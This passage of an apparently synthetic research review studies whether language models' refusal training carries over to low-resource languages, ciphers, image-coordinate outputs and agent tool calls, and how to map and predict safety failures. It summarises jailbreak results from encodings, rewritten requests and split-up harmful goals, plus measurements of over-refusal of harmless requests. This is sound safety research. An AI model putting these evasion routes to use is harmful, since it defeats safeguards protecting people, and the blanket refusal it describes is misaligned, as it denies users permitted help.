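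A fairer test would train a probe on Tajik prompts, with each harmful prompt paired with a similar harmless one and both checked by native speakers. If this probe worked as well as an English probe does in English, the model would be representing the harm but failing at a later step to refuse. In that case, adding the English refusal direction should make the model refuse far more of the harmful prompts than of the harmless ones. If the Tajik probe did badly on requests that the model could restate correctly, the model would be failing to recognize that they are harmful.

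The answer affects how much a developer can expect English safety data to help in other languages. If the model recognizes harm in Tajik, strengthening the link between recognition and refusal in English might help in both languages, since the model appears to use the same refusal direction for both. If it doesn't recognize the harm, more English examples will probably do little. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) fits the second case better, because training on safety data from high-resource languages alone consistently did worse than its full method, which also included data from other languages.

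## Testing encoded text, images and tool use

Besides translating a harmful request, a user can change its form or setting by encoding the text, asking for the answer as a location in an image, or giving the request to a model that can use tools. Refusal often fails to carry over when the model has to refuse in a type of output that its safety training didn't cover. It carries over better when only the topic, wording or tool is new. Results for encoded text are the hardest to interpret because they depend on whether the model can read the text.

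### Encoded text and the ability confound

The best-known evidence dates from 2023. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the encoding that got past GPT-4's refusals was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, by another team, reported similar failures with ciphers. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), some of those ciphers worked almost every time in several areas of harm.

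A cipher can only get past a model's safety training if the model can decode it. As with low-resource languages, test results therefore mix safety with ability, and there are at least five possibilities:

| What the model does with encoded text | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Can't decode it, and refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Can't decode it, and writes something unrelated | Unrelated text | Unrelated text |
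| Decodes it but doesn't recognize harm | Answers | Answers |
| Decodes it and judges the content | Refuses | Answers |
| Decodes it but refuses anything in that form | Refuses | Refuses |

A test with only harmful encoded requests can't show whether a model refused because it recognized the harm, because it couldn't read the request, or because it refuses all encoded text. A model that learns to decode a cipher may also go from refusing to answering without any change in its safety training, then refuse again once it can judge whether the decoded request is harmful.

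### Harmless requests in the same encoding

The obvious control is to send harmless requests in the same encoding. Wei and colleagues did this in 2023, but with a single prompt, which they scored for ability and not for refusal. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared ten languages) ran the control properly on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, and measured

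harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

| Model | Plain text: harmful, harmless | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful, harmless | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92%, 10% | 82 points | 99%, 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92%, 11% | 81 points | 91%, 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95%, 16% | 79 points | 93%, 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38%, 1% | 37 points | 91%, 63% | 28 points |

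The four models all refused between 91% and 99% of encoded harmful requests, but they differed in how often they also refused encoded harmless ones. Llama refused almost everything, while Qwen still distinguished fairly well between the two kinds. Mistral refused far more harmful requests in encoded text than in plain text, but only because it refused far more requests of both kinds.

All four models could decode at least 88% of this text, so a lack of ability doesn't explain Llama's blanket refusal. To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues added a third condition that kept the instructions normally surrounding the encoded text but left the request in plain English. These instructions alone raised Llama's refusal of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. For Qwen they made almost no difference (11% and 12%), and the encoding itself caused the problem. So Llama seems to treat anything that looks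 like a known type of attack as one domain, whatever it contains. Anyone mapping a model's domains should vary the encoding and the surrounding instructions separately.

Different encodings may not form a single domain either. With a second encoding, Llama's harm gap was 18 points instead of zero. Mistral couldn't decode the second encoding and refused every request, harmful or harmless.

The team also followed one model, Tülu 3, through the three stages of its post-training. Across them, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in encoded text. Post-training helped both forms about equally, so encoded text stayed about 34 points behind. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which fell from 79% to 48% in encoded text. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this, because the refusal rate for those fell from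 99% to 94%.

### Models that can read a request but don't

A model may also be able to decode a request but not do so in normal use. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests, both in their original form and rewritten in three ways that kept the meaning. On average, the models refused 92% to 98% of the original requests, depending on the language, but only 25% to 48% of the rewritten ones.

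When rewriting a request removed the refusal, the model usually produced off-topic text instead, which made up 52% to 64% of the responses to rewritten requests. Only 1.0% of the 12,000 responses contained specific, usable harmful content, and the rate was at most 4.5% for any combination of model and rewriting. Counting every non-refusal as compliance would have made these results look like a severe safety failure.

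To test whether the models could read the rewritten requests, Bin Safi showed them each request with four possible meanings and measured the probability they gave to each answer letter. The models wrote no response, so refusal couldn't affect the result. Each question appeared four times, with the correct meaning in a different position each time, because small models tend to favor one letter regardless of the question.

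In the 12 combinations where the model could handle this question format, it identified the meaning of a request 22 to 80.5 percentage points more often than it answered or refused the same request in a normal conversation. Qwen3-4B, for example, identified the meaning of 78.5% of the requests in one rewriting but refused about 5% of them, whereas it refused 94% of the originals. Choosing among four meanings is easier than working out a meaning unaided, so the test may overstate how much the models understand. Even when a model identified the meaning, it refused only 18% of the time, compared with 8% when it didn't.

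Asking the model to decode each request, then giving it the decoded version to answer, raised refusal rates in 11 of 15 combinations. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86% on one rewriting, compared with 100% on the original requests. The gains were generally larger where the decoding was more accurate. These models could therefore apply the refusal they had learned from ordinary text without new safety data for each rewriting, although the protection is limited by how well they decode.

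Bin Safi also tested whether the models refuse rewritten requests through the same internal direction as the originals. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the original refusal direction eliminated all 17 refusals for a rewriting that the model read only moderately well, but just 12 of 41 (29%) for one that it read well. Bin Safi concludes that the model refuses rewritings it reads well through something other than the original direction. That may be right, but the samples are small, and 29% is not far below the range for ordinary languages, where removing one language's direction eliminated between 33% and 92% of refusals in another.

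Off-topic answers are unlikely to protect more capable models for long. The largest model in the study read two of the three rewritings best, and 4.0% of its responses to one of them contained specific harmful content. Today's leading models are far more capable, so they probably misread fewer such requests.

### Refusing instructions and withholding harmful text

Refusing a harmful instruction and withholding harmful text are different skills. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, separated them by asking five models, all now outdated, to decode text and do nothing else. Some texts were harmful instructions, some were the openings of harmful answers, and some were harmless. Decoding a harmful question doesn't give anyone dangerous help, so they count refusing to do it as over-refusal. Decoding a harmful answer does produce harmful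 text, so a safe model should hold back. They measured both by comparing accuracy:

- instruction refusal = accuracy on harmless text − accuracy on harmful instructions
- generation safety = accuracy on harmless text − accuracy on harmful answers

Ideally, the first difference would be close to zero and the second would be large. On the four easiest schemes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of harmless texts exactly, 46% of harmful instructions and 51% of harmful answers. Its differences were 25 and 20 points, so its accuracy fell slightly more on the instructions, where a drop was less necessary. GPT-4o scored 48%, 42% and 47%, so its accuracy barely fell on either kind of harmful text. These measures treat any drop in accuracy as safety, so a text that was harder to decode would look like a refusal. Difficulty is unlikely to explain Claude's result, because its accuracy on the scheme it decoded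 best fell from 99% on harmless text to 64% on harmful instructions.

The split matters when developers add safeguards outside the model. A safety classifier that checked only GPT-4o's inputs had no effect, evidently because it couldn't recognize the harm in encoded text. The model still decoded 48% of the harmful answers. When the same classifier checked the model's plain-English outputs, that figure fell to 12%, and accuracy on harmless text stayed at 49%. But the output check also blocked most harmful instructions, which Maskey and colleagues count as over-refusal. A developer who doesn't expect users to need harmful instructions decoded might accept this.

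### Images and answers in coordinates

Many vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can answer a question with the coordinates of a point or box on the image. This is called grounding. Software can act on the coordinates, for example by clicking a button or moving a robot toward an object, so a harmful answer can become a harmful action without anyone reading it.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair used the same image and harmful question, but one asked for a written answer and the other for the coordinates of a point or box. They covered direct harm, social bias and robot safety (such as choosing an object that would injure a bystander). Across five models, the average refusal rate was 44% to 76% for written answers, depending on the area, and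 13% to 19% for coordinates. Every model refused less often in every area when asked for coordinates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap, on direct harm, where it refused 93.6% of requests for written answers and 74.1% of requests for coordinates.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with refusals in one form, the other or both, which gives a small transfer matrix. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model refused, except for the last column, which shows the share of harmless questions it refused on a separate benchmark.

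| Safety data in training | Grounding, direct harm | Grounding, robot safety | Written, direct harm | Written, robot safety | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 4.9% | 78.0% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| Written only | 1.8% | 3.0% | 86.5% | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Grounding only | 94.2% | 71.3% | 95.6% | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 68.9% | 92.9% | 79.9% | 24.7% |

For direct harm, the transfer ratio is (1.8 − 9.7) / (94.2 − 9.7) = −0.09 from written answers to grounding, and (95.6 − 78.0) / (86.5 − 78.0) = 2.1 from grounding to written answers. Safety data for written answers therefore didn't help with grounding, while safety data for grounding improved written answers more than their own data did. For social bias, training on written answers alone cut refusal in grounding from 15.0% to zero.

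The comparison slightly disadvantages the written data, which had only 20 refusals, while the grounding data had 100. Shayegani and colleagues point out that those 20 were enough to raise refusal in written answers. But all the training mixtures also had 1,548 ordinary grounding examples, which preserved the model's ability to locate objects. With no grounding refusals to balance them, these examples probably taught the model to return a box whatever the request. The result shows that written refusals couldn't overcome the effect of these examples, and they might do better without them.

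Training on grounding alone also made the model refuse 55.0% of harmless questions, but this seems avoidable. That mixture had no harmless examples with written answers. With safety data in both forms, the model refused 24.7% of harmless questions. Another mixture had no written refusals but still raised refusal of harmful written requests in all three areas, and the model trained on it refused 27.0% of harmless questions.

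Refusal in grounding carried over to robot-safety requests even though the training data had none. But refusal in written answers didn't carry over to coordinates, even for the same kind of harm. For this model, adding more harm topics only as written answers would have missed the bigger gap, which was between written answers and coordinates.

A second model, VisionReasoner-7B, seems to have detected much of the harm without refusing. It writes out its reasoning before giving coordinates, and on the social bias requests, its reasoning favored refusal 64.5% of the time, yet it returned a location for over 99% of them. Its hidden states fit this behavior. Harmful grounding requests lay close to harmless text prompts, while harmful requests for written answers extended further toward prompts that models refuse. After safety training in grounding, both kinds of harmful request moved toward the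 refused prompts, and harmless requests stayed where they were.

### From written refusals to tool calls

An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and use the results. A tool call is another kind of output, and it can take effect before anyone reads the accompanying text. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied the decision to make a call. It tested seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, that had a tool for fetching a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page and was paired with a harmless version that asked for a summary of the same page.

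The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. When they made a call for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time, so someone reading only the text would have thought the model had declined.

Counting only tool calls can be just as misleading. Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page but often gave a harmful answer from memory. Its overall rate of harmful responses was therefore 67.2%, although only 7.8% involved a call. A safety test for agents needs to record the call and the final answer separately.

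To find what the decision depends on, Nawal and colleagues replaced parts of each request with neutral wording. Replacing the requested action changed the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the level of detail. Replacing the action also changes the request's meaning and sometimes makes it sound unnatural, so the 19 points may not be due to harmfulness alone. But when requests had the same harmful topic and a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models fetched the page for nearly all of them. A list of topics is a poor guide to how these models divide up requests, at least for tool calls.

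The most direct test of transfer was to train the models on written refusals and then count tool calls. The training set had 80 harmful requests with written refusals, 80 harmless requests with normal answers, and no tool calls. In three models, training cut the rate of calls on new harmful requests by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and the models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. In the other four, training disrupted tool use in general. Two models stopped making calls even for harmless requests, one repeated fragments of calls, and one made only 80.7% of the harmless calls.

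Written refusals carried over cleanly to tool calls in only three of seven models, and even those three still made some harmful calls. Each model was trained only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between them. Steering with the direction for written refusal cut the rate of calls by 71.4 points in one model but raised it by 11.9 in another. The tool only read pages, so the results don't show whether models are more careful with tools that send messages or spend money.

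### Why safe behavior may be harder to generalize

Agents face many tasks that their training didn't include. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that learning to do new tasks safely is inherently harder than learning to complete them, because the safe way to do a task can change more abruptly than the way to complete it as the task changes.

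Suppose a drone flies straight to a target. If the target moves ten centimeters, the best route hardly changes. But if a no-fly zone is in the way, moving the target ten centimeters can switch the best route from the left side of the zone to the right. An agent that has learned routes to a few targets can easily guess the routes to others when the way is clear, but not when a no-fly zone blocks it.

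The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. For a function *f* that turns a task into the best behavior, it is the largest possible value of

‖*f*(task 1) − *f*(task 2)‖ / ‖task 1 − task 2‖

Functions with a larger constant are generally harder to learn from examples. Slutzky and colleagues compare the constants for a simple system that control engineers often use:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *Dw*ₜ

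Here *x* is the system's state, *u* is the agent's action and *w* is an outside disturbance. The reward at each step is −*x*ᵀ*Qx* − *u*ᵀ*Ru*, so *R* sets the cost of acting, and *Q*, which defines the task, sets which states are costly. For each *Q*, one controller is best if the agent ignores the worst that disturbances could do, and another is best in the worst case. They call these unsafe and safe. Under certain conditions, they prove that

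Lip(safe) ≥ *α*³ / [‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖)] × Lip(unsafe)

where *α*, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of the three matrices line up. In a system with a single number for its state, *α* is 1. If *B* and *R* are also 1, the factor is 1/(6|*A*|). For *A* = 0.05 it is 3.3, so the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. For *A* = 0.2 it is only 0.83, which doesn't guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive at all. In simulations, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even where the proof's conditions didn't hold.

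Two experiments test the idea in more realistic settings. In one, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter by copying a teacher. In the other, a language model with 1 billion parameters copied GPT-5.2 on customer-records tasks, where the safety rules included warning the user about invalid email addresses. The table shows how far each agent's behavior was from its teacher's. The two settings use different units.

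| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

On new tasks, the quadcopters with safe teachers had six to eight times the error of the one whose teacher ignored safety. For customer records, the error was 57% higher on new tasks than on training tasks with the safe teacher, and 7% higher with the other teacher.

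These numbers measure how closely the agents copied their teachers, not how often they acted dangerously. An agent could take a different route from its teacher and still avoid every banned area. The theory covers only simple systems with disturbances, and both experiments used only imitation. Still, the theory and experiments offer a plausible reason why an agent can learn a new task but lose the safe way of doing it, even if it followed the safety rules well in training.

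### Safety training that carried over

Two other studies found that safety learned on some agent tasks did carry over to new ones. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on tasks where breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on the use of a paid service, earned more reward than any permitted strategy. One copy learned from the task reward alone, while another lost one point if its record of actions contained any violation.

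On tasks with restricted permissions, the starting model finished without violations in 72.9% of attempts. The rate fell to 25.0% for the copy trained on task reward and rose to 91.7% for the copy with the penalty. When the rules allowed more use of the service, the copy with the penalty used the extra allowance without breaking any rules in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 68.8% for the starting model, so the penalty didn't just make the model cautious.

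The safer behavior also appeared when Shen reworded the permissions, set limits for each account instead of overall, or moved the same task to a different workplace. It extended to a new kind of task, in which the evidence needed to release a product changed partway through. The copy trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of these tasks safely, compared with 53.1% for the copy trained on task reward. Transfer between some other kinds of task was weaker. When training covered only software validation, the penalty reduced the rate of profitable violations in resource allocation from 45.2% to 27.4%.

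Most of these comparisons use a model that reward training may have made worse, so part of the difference could come from the penalty preventing that damage. The study used one small model, and the same method generated the training and test tasks. Every task stated its rules, so the model had to follow them in new situations but didn't have to work out what they were.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, studied harmful goals that a user spreads over several requests, so that no single request looks dangerous. They left the agent's model unchanged and added a safety encoder. Before each action, the encoder condenses the whole conversation into eight vectors that guide the model's next step. They trained the encoder to reproduce the model's own safe response to the same goal when a single request stated it openly, so the method extends a refusal the model already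 has.

The training used 55 tasks with a file system. The researchers then tested three models on 295 tasks with eight other tools, including databases, shopping sites and a code repository. The share of harmful goals that the agents carried out fell from 59.0% to 6.1% for one model, from 41.0% to zero for another, and from 63.4% to 6.8% for the third. On 50 harmless tasks, the method caused no unnecessary refusals.

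The tools were new, but harmful goals were split up in the same ways as in training. The gains were much smaller when Dai and colleagues tested a different threat, harmful instructions hidden in the data a tool returns. Attack success fell from 20.7% to 13.1%, from 17.1% to 11.8%, and from 4.1% to 3.5%. These agents seem to separate inputs more by how a harmful goal reaches them than by which tool is involved.

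### What separates the two kinds of case

The kind of output explains a good deal, but not everything:

| Safety training on | Test | Kind of output | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers about images | Coordinates | New | None |
| Coordinates | Written answers about images | New | Strong |
| Written refusals | Tool calls | New | Clean in three of seven models |
| Copying a safe teacher | New tasks | Same | Weak |
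| Penalties for violations | New rules, settings and tasks | Same | Moderate to strong |
| File-system tasks | Eight other tools | Same | Strong |

Transfer from coordinates to written answers was probably strong because the model already refused most harmful written requests about direct harm and social bias, so the coordinate data only had to strengthen that behavior. In the other direction, the written data had little to strengthen because the model almost never refused in coordinates. The decode-first results for rewritten text fit the same explanation, since decoding turns the request into a form the model already refuses.

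The weak result for copying a safe teacher suggests that it also matters whether the safe action is the same for every task. The safety encoder mostly has to make the agent stop, and stopping is the same action with a database as with a shopping site. A safe action that never changes has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The quadcopter, by contrast, has to find a different safe route for each target. The penalty-trained model also had to find a different safe strategy for each task, but it could read the rules and learn from its own attempts instead of copying a teacher.

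These explanations are tentative, because the studies also differ in their models, training methods and measures of safety, and no study varied the kind of output and the safe action independently. The clearest part of the evidence still supports training with some refusals and harmless examples for each kind of output a model can produce, such as written answers, coordinates and tool calls. A few topics per kind of output may be enough at first, since grounding refusals carried over to a type of harm that the training data didn't include.

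## Checking whether the map predicts failures

A map of a model's domains is worth making only if it predicts where the model will fail. To test this, a developer collects harmful requests that weren't used to make the map and uses the map to predict which ones the model will answer. These predictions have to be more accurate than both those based on the developer's own list of topics and those based on features that are easy to look up, such as the prompt's length or how much text exists in its language. Otherwise, the developer can plan from the list without analyzing the model's hidden states.

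### A fair test

The first step is to give the model each test prompt many times, since a single answer is noisy, and record how often it complies. The next is to fit the same simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to three sets of features:

- **Human taxonomy:** the prompt's topic, plus its language and format if the developer's list includes them.
- **Baselines:** language resource level, prompt length, alarming keywords, and other models' compliance rates on the same prompt.
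- **Map:** the prompt's domain, its distance from the nearest safety training data, and the strength of the harmfulness and refusal signals in its hidden state.

If every comparison uses the same classifier, any difference in accuracy comes from the features. The usual score is AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt the model answers gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen prompt it refuses.

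The choice of what to hold out matters most. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The AUC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996 when all the datasets were mixed and a random fifth of the prompts was held out at a time, but 0.912 when one whole dataset was held out at a time. The probes had partly learned which dataset a prompt came from, which helped because many datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

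Fomin also measured how much each sparse autoencoder feature depended on particular datasets:

retention = the smallest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with all the data)

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.1, so it probably reflects that dataset rather than malice in general. Between 28% and 44% of the top features were shortcuts of this kind.

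Other work shows the same drop. A detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) scored 100% on a random split and 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types missing from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test rows began with the same 50 characters as a training row. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) used hidden states to predict which jailbreak attempts would succeed, which is closer to what a map has to do. Their probes were at least 70% accurate on attack families included in training, and over 80% accurate in three of the five models. On a family missing from training, accuracy often fell below chance.

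Holding out topics can also be unfair to the human list, which has no failure rate for a topic it has never included. The map would then do better only because the list had no data to predict from. Holding out a language or a format is fairer, since the list can still use the topic. The multilingual results described earlier suggest that other models' failures on the same prompts will be the strongest baseline.

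An AUC from a small test needs a confidence interval. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used the strength of a model's harm signal to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. The AUC was 0.63 at one layer and 0.72 at the best layer, while prompt length and alarming keywords did no better than chance (0.50 to 0.54). But the test had only 70 prompts, and a standard formula puts the 95% interval around 0.63 at roughly 0.50 to 0.76. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also inflates the 0.72.

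The most important interval is for the difference in AUC between the map and the best baseline. Suppose the map's AUC is 0.78, the baseline's is 0.74, and resampling the prompts gives an interval of −0.01 to 0.09 for the difference. The map may be better, but the test hasn't shown that it is. AUC also measures only ranking, not the level of risk. A map could rank every Swahili form correctly and still predict 5% compliance where the true rate is 40%. A developer should therefore also compare predicted and actual rates in each held-out group.

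### Earlier attempts to predict transfer

Researchers have found it hard to predict how training on one kind of input will affect another. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models, which judge which of two answers follows an instruction better, on 69 pairs of training and test data. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python programming questions was right on 84% of questions about US history. Yet models trained on ordinary instructions preferred plainly disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Someone judging by topic similarity would probably have expected trouble with the history questions and none with the $100 prompts.

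A crude rule, choosing the answer whose text was more predictable to the original model, predicted much of this. For each test set, Clymer and colleagues measured how often the rule chose the correct answer. This rate had a correlation of 0.7 with the trained model's accuracy. The trained model agreed with the rule on 70% of test examples but was correct on only 66%. Even the best of seven training methods was close to chance, or worse, on 6 of the 15 hardest pairs.

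Smaller models better predicted the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Across the 69 pairs, its accuracy correlated at 0.74 with that of a 3-billion-parameter model and at 0.95 with that of a 13-billion-parameter model. These models only choose between given answers, so the results may not hold for models that write their own.

A later attempt measured how unsafe behavior spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on others. For each pair of topics, the two rates roughly followed a line:

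Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If *α* is −0.5 and *β* is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would give it on 31% of home-repair questions. If the medical rate is 84%, the predicted home-repair rate is 62%.

With all five models pooled, the line explained at least 90% of the variation for nearly every pair of topics tested. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were weaker, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The method needs a separate line for each pair of topics, so it can help with a new model but not with a topic that nobody has measured.

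In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted whether fine-tuning on a dataset would make a model noticeably more prone to a failure such as deception, before doing any fine-tuning. Their forecaster combines an AI auditor's reading of the data with how often that failure usually appears and how prone the model already is to it. With both models and datasets held out, its AUC was 0.801, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading models that were simply asked the question.

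The improvement looks smaller on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The forecaster scored 0.134, but only about 22% of the test cases were positive, so predicting 22% every time would score about 0.17. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which can differ from what a model does in conversation. Still, their design is a good one to copy for testing maps, because it has several simple baselines and a test set that is new in two ways.

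### Whether one model's map fits another

Even a map that passes the test may describe only one model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how far failures carry over between similarly trained models. They used 25 data recipes, each a different way of choosing and filtering pretraining text. For each recipe, they took three 1-billion-parameter models whose pretraining runs differed only in random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models in total.

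They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it didn't refuse. Then they compared these rates, prompt by prompt, between pairs of models. Twenty responses leave some noise, which lowers correlations, so they corrected for it:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(*ρ*ₐ*ρ*ᵦ)

Here *r* is the measured correlation, and *ρ*ₐ and *ρ*ᵦ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates, estimated by comparing one half of each model's responses with the other half. For one pair, the correction raised the correlation from 0.771 to 0.813.

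| What two models share | Correlation between their failures | Prompts that nearly always break one model and also nearly always break the other | Attack rankings reversed (leads of 10 to 20 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes, and it held when the team replaced the safety data for one recipe. Reusing the same seed raised the correlation only slightly. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its own seed, and the average correlation among the three runs was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs of that recipe with different seeds. The two reruns differed from each other only through tiny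 random variations in the hardware's arithmetic.

The data recipe explained 49% of the variance in average failure rates, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of the safety training examples 19%. So a recipe can raise the failure rate of a whole family of models, while differences in which prompts models fail on come more from the run than from the recipe. The 49% estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 12% to 70%. When a second judge model labeled the responses, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%.

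A developer therefore can't assume that an existing map fits a newly pretrained model, even one with the same data and safety training. But a correlation of about 0.8 is high, and the broad features of a map carry over. A model from another run of the same recipe failed only about 7% less often than the first model on the tenth of prompts that broke the first model most often. The correlation between runs of the main recipe was 0.89 for harmful requests with no jailbreak.

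Combinations of features carry over much less well. In one part of the test, Chang and colleagues put 300 harmful requests into 91 jailbreak templates. When they removed the average effect of each template and each request, the correlation between runs of the same recipe fell to about 0.42, while the correlation between models sharing a run stayed at about 0.95. This suggests that if a map shows a model is weak on forms in general, that may hold for the next model, but a finding that it is weak on forms about fraud and fine on forms about weapons needs a new test.

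The hidden states help explain this. Refusal directions from different runs were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of −0.02, and one model's direction had almost no effect in another. After a rotation aligned the two models' hidden states, the other model's direction had on average 90% of the effect of the model's own direction. The runs seem to have similar mechanisms in different coordinates. They also differ in how strongly each prompt activates the mechanism. Setting a model's activation strength on every prompt to another run's value, one number per prompt, closed about half the gap between the two runs' patterns of failure.

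Probes from an old model may therefore be reusable on a new one if the two models' hidden states are aligned. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred safety probes from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 3-billion-parameter one by aligning their hidden states on the same texts. A jailbreak probe had an AUC of 0.523 on the smaller model, barely above chance, when those texts were movie reviews, and 0.941 when they were unlabeled texts about safety topics. Reusing probes saves labeling work, but a developer still needs to measure which prompts the new model answers.

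All the models in the main comparison had 1 billion parameters. The gap between models that share a run and models that share only a recipe also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but nobody has measured it in models the size of today's leading ones. That would require several full pretraining runs at that size.

### How later fine-tuning changes the map

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model for their own tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Averaged over all six orders, compliance with harmful requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama-3-8B. In Llama, the final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending only on the order. Knowing which datasets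 a model was trained on is therefore not enough to update its map.

They then tried replay, which mixes earlier kinds of example back into training. They added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples and used them in two ways. One trained the model on written refusals and helpful answers. The other trained it to match the original model's output probabilities. These are the results for Mistral, averaged over three task orders:

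| Fine-tuning | Cosine with the original refusal direction | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and written answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and original outputs | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Tasks and both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |

Task training alone rotated the refusal direction about as much as training with written answers did, but task training made the model less safe, while written answers cut harmful compliance almost to zero. Matching the original outputs kept the direction nearly fixed and preserved most of the original model's unsafe behavior. A developer who tracked only the direction would have misjudged all three methods. Tracking only harmful compliance would also have been misleading, because the version that complied with 1.0% of harmful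 requests refused two-thirds of the harmless ones.

The refusal direction can also stop being useful. After Llama trained on written answers, removing its newly computed refusal direction eliminated only 6% of refusals, compared with 71% after training on the original outputs. The model trained on written answers must refuse largely through something else, though the study checked only one layer per model, so the mechanism may have moved to another layer.

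A small fixed set of prompts, rerun after every fine-tune, may be enough to show when the map needs redrawing. If the model's failure rates on those prompts change, the old map probably no longer fits. Chang and colleagues used failure rates on 50 random prompts to identify a model's pretraining run among 75 candidates, and were right 98% of the time, even after the model's safety training was repeated. They didn't test this after fine-tuning on new tasks.

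### False gaps and hidden ones

A judge model that mislabels responses can create a gap that isn't there. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the judge put the average rate of non-refusal at 52.8%, but a check of its labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. An error of the same size everywhere would do little harm to a map. But if a model complies with 20% of harmful requests in two formats, and the judge mistakes 5% of refusals for compliance in one format and 30% in the other, the measured rates will be 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 24% and 20% + 0.30 × 80% = 44%. A developer would then add training data to close a gap that came entirely from the judge. Having people label a sample of responses from every domain would reveal the error.

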